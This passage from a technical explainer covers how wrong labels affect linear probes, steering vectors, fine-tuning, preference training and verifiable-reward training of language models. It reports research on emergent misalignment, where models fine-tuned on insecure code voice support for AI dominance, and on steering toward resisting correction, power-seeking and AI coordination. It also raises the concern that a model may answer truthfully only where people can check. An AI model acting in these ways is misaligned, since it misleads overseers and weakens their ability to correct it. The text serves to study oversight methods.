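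The code reviewers from the vacation program made both kinds of labelling error. On their first look, 65 per cent of them caught the SQL injection, which gives a signal strength of 0.3. Only 21 per cent caught the unchecked quantity, which gives a signal strength of zero. If five such reviewers voted independently, a majority would catch the injection about 76 per cent of the time and the unchecked quantity about 7 per cent of the time. With more reviewers, the majority would catch the injection more often and the unchecked quantity less often.

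### Which losses resist random errors

The difference of means has a special place in the theory of loss functions, the formulas that training minimizes. van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, study what they call the unhinged loss. For a label y of +1 or −1 and a score v, it is:

loss = 1 − yv

Flipping the label changes this to 1 + yv. If a share ρ of the labels are flipped at random, the average loss on an example is:

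(1 − ρ)(1 − yv) + ρ(1 + yv) = 1 − (1 − 2ρ) yv

The errors only rescale the part that depends on the score, so among weight vectors of a given length the same one is still best. That best vector is proportional to the average of y times the activation, which for balanced classes is the difference of means. Up to scaling and shifting, the unhinged loss is the only convex loss with a strong form of this robustness. (A convex loss is one whose curve never bends downwards, which makes it easy to minimize.)

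Most probes use other losses, such as the logistic loss, which approaches zero as the score for the correct label rises. *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2009) proves that a broad class of these losses can fail when labels are flipped at random. For any loss in the class and any nonzero flip rate below one half, there is a dataset that a linear classifier could separate perfectly before the flips, but on which training with the flipped labels produces a classifier that is wrong half the time.

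The dataset has four examples, all positive. One is at (1, 0), one at (γ, 5γ) and two at (γ, −γ), where γ is a small number. The direction (1, 0) gives all of them positive scores, but three of the scores are tiny, and making them large requires large weights. With large weights, a copy of the example at (1, 0) with its label flipped produces a very large loss. Training reduces the loss by tilting the direction towards (γ, 5γ), so far that both examples at (γ, −γ) get negative scores. Stopping training early does not prevent this.

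Van Rooyen and colleagues tried the same arrangement with 800 training examples and flipped 40 per cent of the labels. The unhinged loss still classified everything correctly, while the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, had an average error of 42 per cent. This is a constructed worst case, and Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, trace the failure to the linear model rather than to the loss. A fine-tuned network can adjust its answer to the large example without changing its answers to the small ones, so the same trade-off doesn't arise.

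A classifier that is robust to random label errors does no worse than it would have with clean labels, but it can still be inaccurate. Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, give an example in which every label is correct and the unhinged loss gives a classifier that is wrong half the time. All the examples are again positive, with a quarter at (1, 0), a quarter near (0.05, 1) and half at (0.05, −0.1). The large activations dominate the average, which is about (0.29, 0.20), so the last group scores about −0.006 and is wrongly classified as negative.

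Real data usually causes less trouble, but the same trade-off can appear. On one standard dataset that van Rooyen and colleagues tested, training with clean labels gave an error of 19 per cent with the unhinged loss and 5 per cent with the hinge loss. When a fifth of the labels were flipped, the error was still 19 per cent with the unhinged loss but rose to 21 per cent with the hinge loss.

Least squares seems to offer the best of both. Random flips only rescale its weights too, because the labels affect them only through the average of y times the activation. The difficulty is that it also has to estimate how the entries of the activation vary together. With too few examples it fits the wrong labels as well, so teams usually add a penalty on large weights. With a penalty of strength λ, the weights in the persuasiveness example become:

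0.8 / (1 + λ) and 0.6 / (9 + λ)

As λ grows, these weights become proportional to (0.8, 0.6), the difference of means. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that a strong enough penalty moves most common losses towards the difference of means, which makes them robust to random errors too. But in the persuasiveness example, any λ above 5.4 makes the probe classify by persuasiveness. Im and Li show that when a classifier starts near zero, the first step of gradient descent also points close to the difference of means. Stopping training early can therefore have a similar effect to a strong penalty, protecting the probe from random errors but exposing it to systematic ones.

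### Steering with a turned direction

A direction that has turned by 37 degrees may be useless for classifying statements but still good for steering. In a post for EleutherAI, Belrose proves that the difference of means is in one sense the safest direction to steer along when the labels are biased. The proof allows for labels that reflect human misconceptions, and for a model that uses a somewhat different concept from the one people had in mind.

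Suppose the model computes its own concept of truth as the dot product of the activation with some unknown vector b. Belrose assumes only that, with a suitable constant added, this readout predicts the flawed labels better than giving every example the same score. Then b must have a positive dot product with the difference of means, because otherwise the readout would on average be no higher for examples labelled true than for those labelled false, and it couldn't beat a constant score. Steering along the difference of means therefore always raises the model's readout of truth. Steering along any other direction would lower the readout for some b that fits the assumption.

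In the persuasiveness example, b is (1, 0), and its dot product with (0.8, 0.6) is 0.8. The first entry of a false statement's activation has to rise by 2 to match a true statement's, so the team adds 2.5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (2, 1.5). This also raises the second entry by 1.5, which moves the activation a quarter of the 6 units from unpersuasive to persuasive.

The guarantee is only that steering moves the readout the right way. It doesn't cover the size of the change or rule out side effects. It also doesn't apply to detection, where the same direction was right only half the time.

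### When a model memorizes wrong labels

A fine-tuned model can go wrong even when the errors are random, because it has enough parameters to learn individual examples. With the logistic loss, each example pulls the model's prediction towards its label with a strength equal to the gap between them. Suppose a random 20 per cent of labels are wrong. At first the model gives both answers a probability of 0.5, so every label pulls equally hard, and the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones because there are four times as many.

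As the model improves, the correctly labelled examples pull less and the mislabelled ones pull more. When the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8, the two sides balance:

0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2 × 0.8

If the model can't distinguish mislabelled examples from correctly labelled ones, training converges on a model that is less confident than it should be but gives the right answers. Because every text differs from the others in some detail, a large model can also learn the wrong answers for particular mislabelled texts. This can make it answer incorrectly on similar texts it hasn't seen.

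Early stopping helps because the model learns the shared pattern before the individual exceptions. More data helps because it gives each mislabelled text more correctly labelled neighbours. It also lets the team train on each example only once, so the model has no chance to memorize it through repetition. Neither remedy works as well for systematic errors, since new examples contain the same mistakes, so OpenAI's student models could begin copying their supervisors' errors before finishing a single pass through the data.

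Zhu and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. As they flipped more labels at random, accuracy fell for a network whose layers were all trained on the noisy labels, but barely changed for a linear classifier trained on the fixed activations of a network that had learned without those labels. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, many times more than the number of entries in each activation, so the linear classifier could not memorize the noisy labels.

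A linear classifier on the activations of DINOv2, a large image model, was also 95.7 per cent accurate on a version of the dataset where human errors made 40 per cent of the labels wrong. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the most likely label was wrong for at most about 4 per cent of images. This is good evidence that human labels can be very noisy and still work for a linear classifier. But people rarely share a misconception about what a truck looks like. With ten categories, wrong labels can also be spread over nine alternatives, so the right label can be the most common even if well under half of the labels are right. A question about whether code is safe has only two answers, so the right one needs more than half of the labels to be the most common.

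### Errors that a small probe can learn

A probe's limited capacity keeps it from memorizing thousands of separate exceptions, but it needs only one weight to track persuasiveness. The next table compares three methods on variations of the persuasiveness example, assuming unlimited data. The flexible model gives each kind of statement whichever label is more common for that kind.

| When annotators follow persuasiveness | Correct labels | Difference of means | Least squares | Flexible model |
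|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a random 20% of statements | 90% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| On all medical statements (20% of the total) | 90% | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| On a random 60% of statements | 70% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When a random fifth of the labels are wrong, the flexible model is right every time and the difference of means, which has the least freedom to fit the labels, does worst. In the medical case, the flexible model learns the annotators' rule exactly, including its mistakes. Least squares can't express a rule that switches from truth to persuasiveness for one topic, so it arrives at the same weights as before and gets everything right. It would lose this advantage if the activations also had directions for combinations such as "persuasive and medical", which a capable model may well have.

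The effect on code review depends on what the flaws have in common. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 snippets permit SQL injection, 100 have an unchecked quantity and 800 are safe. In a simple model, the activation is (1, 1) for injection flaws, (1, −1) for unchecked quantities and (0, 0) for safe code. The first entry represents danger, and the second separates the two kinds of flaw. If reviewers catch 65 per cent of the injection flaws and 21 per cent of the unchecked quantities, and never flag safe code, the difference between the mean activations of flagged and unflagged snippets is about (0.88, 0.56).

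Injections then score 1.44, unchecked quantities 0.32 and safe code 0. The direction still ranks unchecked quantities above safe code, even though reviewers miss most of them. This ranking relies on the further assumption that reviewers never flag safe code, so it doesn't contradict the result about zero signal strength. The few unchecked quantities that reviewers catch are enough to separate this flaw from safe code, helped by what it shares with injections. But if reviewers missed every unchecked quantity, the direction would be about (0.86, 1.07), and unchecked quantities would score −0.21, lower than safe code.

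## How much wrong data steering, probes and fine-tuning tolerate

Experiments on real models broadly support the theory that random errors do limited harm. Steering vectors and fine-tuned models usually perform only slightly worse when 10 or 20 per cent of their training examples are wrong at random, but often much worse at 40 per cent. Errors that follow a pattern tend to do more harm. Very few studies have tested both finding directions and fine-tuning on the same wrong labels, so it is still unclear whether directions tolerate them better.

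### Corrupting the data behind a steering vector

Anderson and colleagues steered three chat models (Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B) towards six behaviours: coordinating with other AIs, preferring immediate rewards, resisting correction, and seeking power, wealth or survival. Each behaviour had 1,000 questions, each with one answer that showed the behaviour and one that didn't. They computed a difference-of-means vector from 800 of these answer pairs and tested it on the other 200. They scored the vector by how strongly it made the model favour the answer that showed the behaviour, measured in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

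They then corrupted up to 40 per cent of the training pairs by replacing them with random strings of characters, swapping the positive and negative answers, or substituting pairs from one of the other five behaviours. Steering mostly still worked when they corrupted no more than 10 to 20 per cent of the pairs. Random text did little harm even at 40 per cent, but swapping the answers in more than 20 per cent of the pairs clearly weakened steering for most behaviours.

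Simple averaging explains most of this. Let v be the clean vector and ρ the share of corrupted pairs. Random text has the same average activation in both groups, so it cancels in the subtraction and leaves (1 − ρ)v. Swapped pairs are random flips, so they leave (1 − 2ρ)v. Pairs for another behaviour, whose own vector is u, give:

corrupted vector = (1 − ρ)v + ρu

The table applies these formulas with ρ = 0.3, assuming that u and v are equally long. It uses two cosine similarities that Anderson and colleagues measured in Llama. The direction for coordinating with other AIs had a similarity of 0.80 with the direction for seeking power and −0.67 with the direction for resisting correction. A similarity of −1 would mean opposite directions.

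| What replaces 30% of the pairs | Length along the clean vector | Angle from it |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | 0.70 | 0° |
| The same pairs with answers swapped | 0.40 | 0° |
| Pairs for a similar behaviour (0.80) | 0.94 | 11° |
| Pairs for a conflicting behaviour (−0.67) | 0.50 | 24° |

The measured vectors followed the same pattern.

Some of the damage from swapping comes from the design of the test. The researchers tuned the steering strength once for each model and behaviour, using the clean vector, and then kept it fixed. They note that a team able to retune the strength would be "almost totally immune" to this kind of corruption. But retuning requires a reliable way to judge the model's outputs, which the team may lack.

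Retuning doesn't help when the vector's direction has changed. In Llama, mixing in pairs about resisting correction made the coordination vector worse at producing coordination and made the model more inclined to resist correction. By the formula, this happens because corruption reverses part of the vector's effect. The clean coordination vector steers the model away from resisting correction, with a component of −0.67 along that behaviour's vector. The component weakens to −0.17 at 30 per cent corruption and becomes positive just above 40 per cent. In a few cases with the two larger models, the added behaviour did not increase.

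Corruption is harder to notice when the behaviour mixed in is similar to the intended one. It sometimes improved steering towards the intended behaviour while still making the other one more common. A team that tested only the intended behaviour could miss this. General benchmarks might not reveal it either, since corruption hardly changed the models' scores on 100 general-knowledge questions.

This mixture has the same form as the persuasiveness example, in which the turned vector could still steer towards truth but was useless for classifying statements. So a classifier built from the same averages may not tolerate 20 per cent corruption, even though steering does. The swaps in these experiments were also random, unlike the errors of reviewers who keep missing the same flaw.

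### An average that discounts outliers

Anderson and colleagues also tried to repair the vector by replacing the ordinary averages with Lee and Valiant's robust average. This method uses the ordinary average to find the central region of a group of activations, then averages again, giving activations outside that region less weight the further away they are. If a fifth of the "positive" group are swapped negatives, the ordinary average lies closer to the true positives, so the swapped examples tend to be further out and get less weight.

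The method had almost no effect on clean data. When up to 30 per cent of the data was random text, steering with the method was indistinguishable from steering with the clean pairs alone. The method also nearly matched the clean result when answers were swapped, except when around 40 per cent were swapped, and it removed most of the effect of conflicting behaviours.

The method was less reliable when the added behaviour resembled the intended one. When the researchers mixed power-seeking pairs into the wealth-seeking data, it treated genuine wealth-seeking examples as outliers, and the resulting vector was closer to power-seeking than the ordinary difference of means was.

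The failure matters for real labels because distance from the centre shows only that an example is unusual. If reviewers correctly flag a few snippets with a rare flaw, the method could discount those labels. It could also give full weight to a mistake that many reviewers share.

Other robust averages mostly gave the same results as the ordinary average, and some found no outliers at all. The researchers suspect this is because the activations don't follow the bell-shaped distribution these methods assume and each activation has more entries than there are examples. Using 8,068 training pairs instead of 800 made the results less variable but otherwise changed little.

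### Steering varies even with clean data

Anderson and colleagues rotated some steering vectors directly, by adding artificial activations that made up 30 per cent of the data. Steering weakened as the angle from the original vector grew, but the results varied widely over three runs, and for some behaviours a rotated vector worked better on average than the original. They conclude that a cone of directions can steer a model, which helps to explain why moderate corruption often has little effect.

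Their scores are averages over 200 questions, which can hide large differences between questions. Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that the same steering vector can have very different effects on different inputs. They also found that how well a behaviour can be steered depends more on the dataset than on the model. So a team that sees weak steering can't assume wrong labels are the cause.

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) trains a classifier to predict how strongly to steer each input. When the researchers added heavy noise to the classifier's training activations, its predictions moved towards 0.5 for every input. This roughly halved the steering strength, but the method still did no worse than ordinary steering. The method failed safely in this test, but the noise only made the activations uninformative and did not change the labels. Systematic errors in the labels could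 instead teach the classifier to steer the wrong inputs.

### Probes on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test of how label noise affects probes. They used 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. Their main results are for Gemma 2 9B, with up to 1,024 training examples per dataset. They randomly flipped between 0 and 50 per cent of the training labels, in 11 steps, and tested the probes on unflipped labels.

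The study compares logistic regression on the activations with logistic regression on features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. These features often have recognizable meanings, and the researchers hoped this would make a probe trained on them less likely to fit wrong labels. For the noise test, they kept the 128 features, out of about 16,000, whose averages differed most between the two classes.

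On average, the feature probes did no better than ordinary logistic regression at any level of noise, and they seemed to do worse as the noise increased. This may be partly because the features are chosen using the same flipped labels. The paper plots the decline but gives no figures for it. With half the labels flipped, no method can be expected to beat guessing.

The researchers point out that a team would also have flipped labels in the data it uses to choose between methods. Random flips shrink the measured difference between two probes, so with 40 per cent of labels flipped, a real advantage of 0.05 in AUROC would appear as 0.01. About 200 examples, a fifth of the training data here, are too few to measure a difference that small reliably.

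Kantamneni and colleagues also found unintentional labelling mistakes in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. For example, "In front of them happen" is labelled as grammatical. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from the label in 25 per cent of cases. In an earlier check, native speakers had disagreed with 13 per cent of the labels.

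They then trained classifiers on the original labels and compared them with the majority vote. On sentences where the majority vote differed from the original label, a single autoencoder feature was the most accurate, followed by the 128-feature probe and then ordinary logistic regression. This suggests that simpler classifiers reproduced fewer of the labeling mistakes. But all three had about the same accuracy over the whole test set, so the single feature must have been worse on the other sentences. Any classifier whose predictions often differ from its training labels will look accurate on examples where those labels are wrong.

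Some papers use "noise" to mean something other than wrong labels. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) removes features from a steering vector if their meaning is unrelated to the intended behaviour. The method is meant for small training sets, such as those with fewer than 100 examples, where chance differences add irrelevant features. It does not correct any labels, but it could still help with a systematic error, for example by removing persuasiveness from a truth vector, if someone recognized persuasiveness as irrelevant.

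### Flipped labels in fine-tuning

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports results for supervised fine-tuning of three older models: GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (0.5 billion) and Llama 2 (7 billion). For sentiment, the researchers switched "positive" and "negative" labels. For questions about a passage, they replaced the correct answer with one from another example. The table gives sentiment results as accuracy and question results as F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer.

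| Task | Model | 0% wrong | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Sentiment | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Sentiment | Llama 2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Questions | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| Questions | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Questions | Llama 2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |

With 20 per cent of the labels wrong, the models lost less than four points on sentiment and up to seven on questions. With 40 per cent wrong, they lost between 4 and 37 points. Individual figures are not very reliable, since Llama 2 did better on sentiment with 30 per cent wrong labels than with none, and better on questions with 40 per cent than with 30.

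The large losses on sentiment suggest that the models memorized individual wrong labels, since most labels are still right even when 40 per cent are wrong. Training fewer parameters didn't prevent the losses. GPT-2 reached 73.9 per cent with LoRA, compared with 75.5 when the researchers trained all of its weights. But the paper cites earlier work by Kim and colleagues that found methods such as LoRA generally more robust than training all the weights at error rates of 20 to 60 per cent.

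### Flipped preferences

Developers often train chatbots on pairs of replies in which a person has marked the better one. One common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that noisy pairs usually make up 20 to 40 per cent of real datasets.

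DPO seems to tolerate randomly flipped preferences quite well. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), flipping 40 per cent of preferences lowered DPO's win rate, the share of comparisons its replies won, from 84.5 to 79.6 per cent on one dataset and from 60.3 to 55.5 per cent on another. These figures are averages over ten runs.

The paper proposes losses that, like the unhinged loss, are minimised by the same model with or without random label flips. On the first dataset, the score of a model trained with one of these losses fell from 85.8 to 82.1 per cent when 40 per cent of the labels were flipped. That drop is smaller than DPO's, but results varied by one or two points between runs.

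Wang and colleagues explain how DPO can overfit wrong labels. Let Δ be the margin by which the model favours the reply that the label prefers. DPO pulls hardest when Δ is very negative, which means that the model strongly disagrees with the label. Mislabelled pairs often fall into this group. Their alternative is:

loss = −log((e^Δ + a) / (e^Δ + 1)), where a = η / (1 − η)

η is the assumed share of flipped pairs, and setting it to zero gives ordinary DPO. If η is 0.2, a is 0.25. For a pair with Δ = −4, DPO pulls with a strength of 0.98 out of 1, while the corrected loss pulls with 0.05. For a pair with Δ = 0, where the model has no preference, the strengths are 0.50 for DPO and 0.30 for the corrected loss. The corrected loss therefore concentrates training on pairs the model is unsure about.

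Like OpenAI's confidence loss, the correction relies on the model being right when it strongly disagrees with a label. The theory also assumes that every pair has the same flip rate.

Real errors may not satisfy that assumption. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested flips whose probability depended on the content of the pair. DPO and a related method, SimPO, got worse rapidly as the share of flips increased. A version of DPO that learned to predict which pairs were flipped did better throughout. Predicting flips may be more useful for systematic errors than assuming a single noise rate, but it works only if something in the data makes the flips predictable.

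### Wrong answers as rewards

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program compares their final answers with the recorded one, and training makes the matching solutions more likely. Some researchers had reported that this works almost as well when the recorded answers are wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined one dataset of supposedly wrong answers and found that at least 16 per cent were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and the checking program had failed to recognize some correct answers written in a different format.

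After removing these, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong answers. On three sets of maths problems, its accuracy was 8.5 to 10 per cent lower than when it was trained on correct answers. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format, so the wrong answers seem to have taught it little besides the format. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 per cent when 10 per cent were wrong to 9.8 per cent when all were wrong.

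The wrong answers had come from the same model. During training, the model received 149 per cent more reward on them than on correct answers, because it already tended to make those mistakes. Using a model's own outputs as labels could reinforce the model's errors in the same way.

Zhu and Kang also tried five modified algorithms with half the answers wrong. All five, including one that used the true error rate to correct the rewards, remained 3.1 to 7.3 per cent below ordinary training on correct answers. They argue that such corrections assume that errors are random, while real errors depend on the question.

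Zhu and Kang's last experiment used human mistakes in a dataset for translating questions into database queries. They checked 600 examples from this popular dataset and corrected 372 of them, or 62 per cent. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 per cent less accurate when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones. This is some of the best evidence on real annotation errors, and it shows that carefully labelling a small set of examples can be worth the effort.

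### When wrong data changes behaviour elsewhere

Fine-tuning on wrong data can also change how a model behaves on other tasks. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code may give harmful advice or speak in favour of AI dominance when asked about something unrelated. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, measured how much wrong fine-tuning data it takes to make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and varied the share that was wrong. With health advice, the misbehaviour appeared when 25 per cent of the examples were subtly wrong. With code, it appeared when 75 per cent of the examples were insecure, and the effect was mild.

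The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that is most active on text by morally questionable characters. Its activity rose substantially when only 5 per cent of the data was bad, well below the share at which the model began to misbehave in the tests. Only about 35 small training steps on secure code almost eliminated the damage.

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples at a time. The table shows the share of answers to coding questions that were poor or dangerous and, after training on financial advice, the share of answers to unrelated questions that were harmful.

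| Wrong training data | Bad coding answers | Harmful answers, obviously wrong advice | Harmful answers, subtly wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 29% | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 49% | 22.5% | 38.9% |

The coding results don't support the abstract's claim that 10 to 25 per cent wrong data dramatically degrades performance. GPT-4o gave bad answers to 4 per cent of the coding questions before any fine-tuning, about the same as after training on 10 or 25 per cent wrong code. The models trained on wrong code gave no harmful answers to unrelated questions, even when 90 per cent of the code was wrong.

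These thresholds range from 25 to more than 90 per cent, so they can't serve as general safety limits. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that measured rates depend on the model, the training data, the judge and the cut-off for counting an answer as misaligned. A model that has simply become less capable can also look misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Stopping training early avoided it in most cases and kept over 90 per cent of task performance.

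Adding harmless data to bad training data doesn't necessarily prevent misalignment. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), mixing in unrelated conversations reduced it only slightly. Correct examples of the same task may work better because they contradict the wrong ones.

Anderson and colleagues showed with mixed datasets that a steering vector can also introduce unwanted behaviour. But a team can restore the original model by switching the vector off.

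### Testing both methods on the same labels

The error rates in these studies can't be compared directly to see which method tolerates the most wrong data. The studies use different measures, including logits, AUROC, accuracy and win rates, and their models range from 124 million to 685 billion parameters. The errors also range from random flips to a model's own mistakes. Even a choice such as fixing the steering strength can determine whether swapped answers look harmful.

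Few studies train both kinds of method on the same flawed labels, which would avoid these problems. OpenAI's 2023 comparison of probes and fine-tuning on weak labels did, but it didn't include a difference of means. The clearest result in favour of probes comes from *LiLAW* (2025), which compared full fine-tuning with a linear probe on CIFAR-100-M, an image dataset, with half the labels wrong. The fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 74.9 to 46.3 per cent, while the probe's fell only from 81.0 to 74.7.

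This difference is large, but it may not apply to truth or safety. The probe was already more accurate than fine-tuning with clean labels, whereas fine-tuning was ten points ahead in OpenAI's language experiments. The task also has many categories, as CIFAR-10 does, so the correct label can remain the most common at higher error rates than on a yes-or-no question.

The GENIES benchmark, from *Generalization Analogies* (Clymer et al., 2023), tests both kinds of method on language models. It trains a method on one kind of example and tests it on another, but doesn't vary the share of wrong labels. The table shows scores for some of these shifts; higher is better.

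| Training data → test data | LoRA | Difference of means | Random probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| History textbook → history fiction | 0.26 | 0.25 | −0.22 |
| Easy code → hard code | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.28 |
| Low-quality → high-quality chat | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Short → long chat | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

No method was consistently best. LoRA and the difference of means performed almost equally well on the first two shifts. The difference of means did much better on the last, but a random probe did almost as well there, so its success may have had little to do with finding the right concept.

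A method that tolerates wrong labels can still be the worse choice if it performs much worse with correct ones. On AxBench, where the labels were accurate, fine-tuning steered so much better than the difference of means that wrong labels would have to cut its score by more than 60 per cent to bring it down to the same level. Prompting did better still and needs no labels, so it is the obvious method to try first for behaviour that people can describe in words. The difference of means is a stronger option for detection, where, with clean labels, it did at least as well as the other methods.

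## From questions people can check to questions they cannot

A team can avoid unreliable labels by training only on questions that people answer correctly, then applying the resulting direction to questions that they can't answer. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization. Nearly all the labels are then right, but the team has to assume that whatever separates true from false on easy questions also separates them on hard ones. In code review, for example, it would train a probe on flaws that every reviewer recognizes and hope that the probe also detects harder ones, such as unchecked quantities.

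To test this assumption, researchers choose hard questions whose answers they know, and use those answers only for scoring.

### Training on Alice's questions, testing on Bob's

Mallen and colleagues built their "quirky" models for such a test. The models answer correctly for Alice and make systematic errors for Bob. The researchers created 12 datasets of yes-or-no questions and fine-tuned eight base models on each, which produced 96 quirky models. Bob's errors follow simple rules. In one dataset, he places a city in the Northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. In another, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, such as 23 + 45 = 78.

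The researchers ranked each dataset by difficulty, using measures such as the size of the numbers or the population of the city. They trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. A good probe therefore has to work on harder questions than any in its training data, and when the model is about to answer wrongly. The table shows the average performance gap recovered (PGR).

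| Method | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions, without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.75 | – |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 0.72 | – |
| Difference of means at the end of the prompt | 0.69 | – |
| Logistic regression at the end of the prompt | 0.68 | – |
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Top principal component | 0.54 | 0.36 |

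Labels helped even when every method used the same easy questions. Logistic regression on contrast pairs reached a PGR of 0.75, while CCS reached only 0.54. CCS needs no labels, so it can also train on hard questions, which ought to be its main advantage. But when the researchers trained it on all the questions, its PGR fell to 0.15 (an AUROC of about 0.58), even though they used the true answers to decide which end of the direction meant "true". So in these experiments, good labels for easy questions helped more than access to hard questions without labels. However, the probes had up to 4,000 training examples, so the results don't show how few labels would be enough.

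CCS was also more sensitive to wording. With Mistral 7B, mixing many prompt templates reduced its PGR from 0.67 to −0.01, while the PGR for the difference of means at the end of the prompt stayed at 0.74.

On Alice's questions, the correct answer is also the answer that the model is about to give, so a probe trained on her labels could learn to detect either one. More labels of the same kind can't remove this ambiguity. On Bob's questions, the two answers differ. Probes in the middle layers mostly tracked the correct answer, while those in later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose lead over guessing was at least 95 per cent of the best layer's lead. If the best layer had an AUROC of 0.90, for example, they would use the first layer to reach 0.88. A team could apply this rule using only labels for easy questions.

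One advantage of CCS and the top principal component was that they rarely tracked the model's output. If they did well on the easy questions, they tended to do well on Bob's hard ones too. Supervised probes were more accurate on average but less predictable in this respect.

The researchers also tried to detect Bob's errors without finding the right answers. They recorded how a probe scored Alice's easy questions at every layer, then measured how unusual each new question's scores were by comparison. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95, depending on the probe.

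These models are quite artificial. Fine-tuning taught them both the correct answers and Bob's errors, so representing both was useful, and a name in the prompt signalled which to give. Real training data rarely marks its errors so clearly. The models also answered Alice's easy questions truthfully by design. Mallen and colleagues point out that a real model might instead follow a rule that agrees with the truth only where people can check. The experiments don't test for this possibility, which is the human simulator again.

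### Prominent features, rare flaws and questions without answers

Canavan and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks make both unlabelled and easy-to-hard methods look better than they are. In these benchmarks truth is usually a prominent feature, true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has an answer. The researchers built datasets that lack each of these properties and tested the methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

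Their easy-to-hard probe learned only from statements that one number is larger than another. Contrast pairs give this task the same form as judging code, though the two seem unrelated. For any question, the probe compares the activations for two opposite replies and estimates which is right. Adding other simple datasets made little difference in early tests.

To test how distractions affect the methods, the researchers gave the 8B model a maths problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and made one of the two, chosen at random, stand out. When they added to the prompt that a professor agreed with that solution, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Earlier experiments with invented characters and random words had shown this weakness in unlabelled search,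 and here it also affected methods that use easy labels. Normalizing within clusters, the remedy that Laurito and colleagues proposed, did not noticeably reduce the effect of the professor's opinion.

On political statements, the easy-to-hard probe, like CCS, matched political leaning better than factual accuracy, even when the prompt was about accuracy. The easy labels were for statements about numbers, which have no political leaning, so training on them provided no evidence that the probe should ignore political leaning. Similarly, when the prompt was about sexual explicitness in online comments, most methods detected toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

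CCS relies on balanced data, so it should work less well when flaws are rare. On maths solutions, CCS and the top principal component became much less accurate when every training example was correct. But they did as well as usual, or better, when every example was incorrect, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising and don't explain.

The more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands. The malicious ones downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. When 99 or 100 per cent of the training sequences were safe, the easy-to-hard probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on the 70B model, and no other method exceeded 0.75. The imbalance did not affect the probe because it trained on number comparisons and never on the commands. But on the 8B model the probe reached only 0.67, whereas CCS reached 0.75 with balanced data, so the probe's success may depend on a capable model.

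The dataset has a flaw that could have helped some methods. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58 per cent of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones, so a method could use the weaker model's style to help tell them apart without recognizing malice. This is less of a concern for the easy-to-hard probe, which could not have learned to detect that style from number comparisons.

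Some questions have no correct answer, and a good method should then be unsure. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political claims about what the law should be, and measured how much of the variation in scores came from the maths:

relative confidence = ½ Var(maths scores) / Var(all scores)

The result is 50 per cent if a method's scores have the same average and spread on both kinds of statement, and rises to 80 per cent if the political scores have half the standard deviation of the maths scores. It was below 60 per cent for every unlabelled and easy-to-hard method, even those with an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. A high score from one of these methods is therefore weak evidence that the question has an answer at all.

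### Ensembles and mixed training

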